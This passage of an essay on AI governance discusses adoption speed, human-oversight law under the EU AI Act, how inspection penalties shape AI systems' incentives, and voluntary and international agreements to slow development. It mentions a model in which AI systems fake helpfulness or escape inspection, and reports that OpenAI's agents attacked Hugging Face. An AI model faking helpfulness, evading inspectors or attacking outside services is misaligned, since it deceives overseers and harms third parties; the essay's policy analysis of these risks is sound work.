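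Evidence from He and colleagues supports the claim that adoption is slow. The company they studied was eager to use AI and did not limit its developers' use of AI tools. Yet developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and took about nine months of use to double. The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

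The same study fits the prediction about supervision less well. Reviewing code is supervision, and the company automated much of it within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that its staff now supervise at a higher level, by deciding which changes an AI reviewer may approve. That reply is reasonable if the staff can tell when the AI reviewer is wrong, but this gets harder as they read less code themselves.

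The essay also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success against professional canvassers is some evidence against that prediction, although donors may not have thought they were acting against their interests.

Slow adoption would give people decades to write laws and learn from mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming able to do nearly everything people do, including supervising, but not on fast adoption. The future Narayanan and Kapoor describe is more likely if people remain better than AI at specifying goals and catching errors. If people lose that advantage, companies may keep human supervisors only where the law requires them.

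### Requiring human oversight by law

If the law requires every company to keep people involved in 5 per cent of the work, none can gain by removing them. In the example, all of them become 17 times faster and none becomes 100 times faster. The law can therefore protect an owner who wants to keep people involved but can't afford to if competitors don't.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this kind of protection for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Developers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, resist trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review reports that an amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028.

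Article 14 of the EU AI Act would preserve people's power to notice and correct mistakes in particular decisions. It would do little to protect their power to decide what AI is for, because the Act exempts military systems and those built purely for scientific research. Armed forces could drop human oversight without breaking this law, and so could companies that serve only customers outside the EU.

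A company could also defect while appearing to comply, by paying someone to approve everything. Regulators could test for this by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the overseer catches.

Heavier penalties would not necessarily help. Lo and Zhao give an example in which inspectors misjudge one AI system in ten and restrict the copying of any that seem unhelpful. Being genuinely helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent, and escaping inspection by 20 per cent. Helpful systems do best only if the penalty reduces growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is smaller, systems do better by ignoring the inspectors, and if it is larger, helpful systems lose so much growth to mistaken penalties that those faking helpfulness do better. The exact figures mean little, but the example shows why regulators should improve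 their inspections before they raise the penalties.

### Agreeing to slow down

Oversight laws leave the machines free to improve faster than people learn to check them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, addressed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

| Step | What it would preserve | Who could defect |
|---|---|---|
| Put outside evaluators inside AI companies | People's chance to notice dangerous behaviour early | A company that keeps its riskiest work away from them |
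| Have AI companies coordinate their pace | Time to check each system before a stronger one replaces it | A company that expects to win by going faster |
| Get governments to cooperate worldwide | The same time, with fewer competitors outside the agreement | A government that wants a military or economic lead |

According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither commitment included a promise to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

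Companies do sometimes pause voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Such pauses are easiest when the danger is obvious and the delay is short. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had taken the risks seriously enough to make the promise, but decided that keeping it alone would put the company at too great a disadvantage.

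Later in September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks. The talks could lead to limits on development, but the agreement did not set any.

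An agreement on the pace of AI development would last only if those bound by it expected to lose by cheating. Suppose a company could gain $10 billion by secretly training a better model, but would end up $40 billion worse off if inspectors discovered it. Cheating is worth the risk unless the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Inspectors have a fair chance of catching cheats while the strongest models need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, more companies and governments will be able to cheat, and they will use smaller sites that are harder to find.
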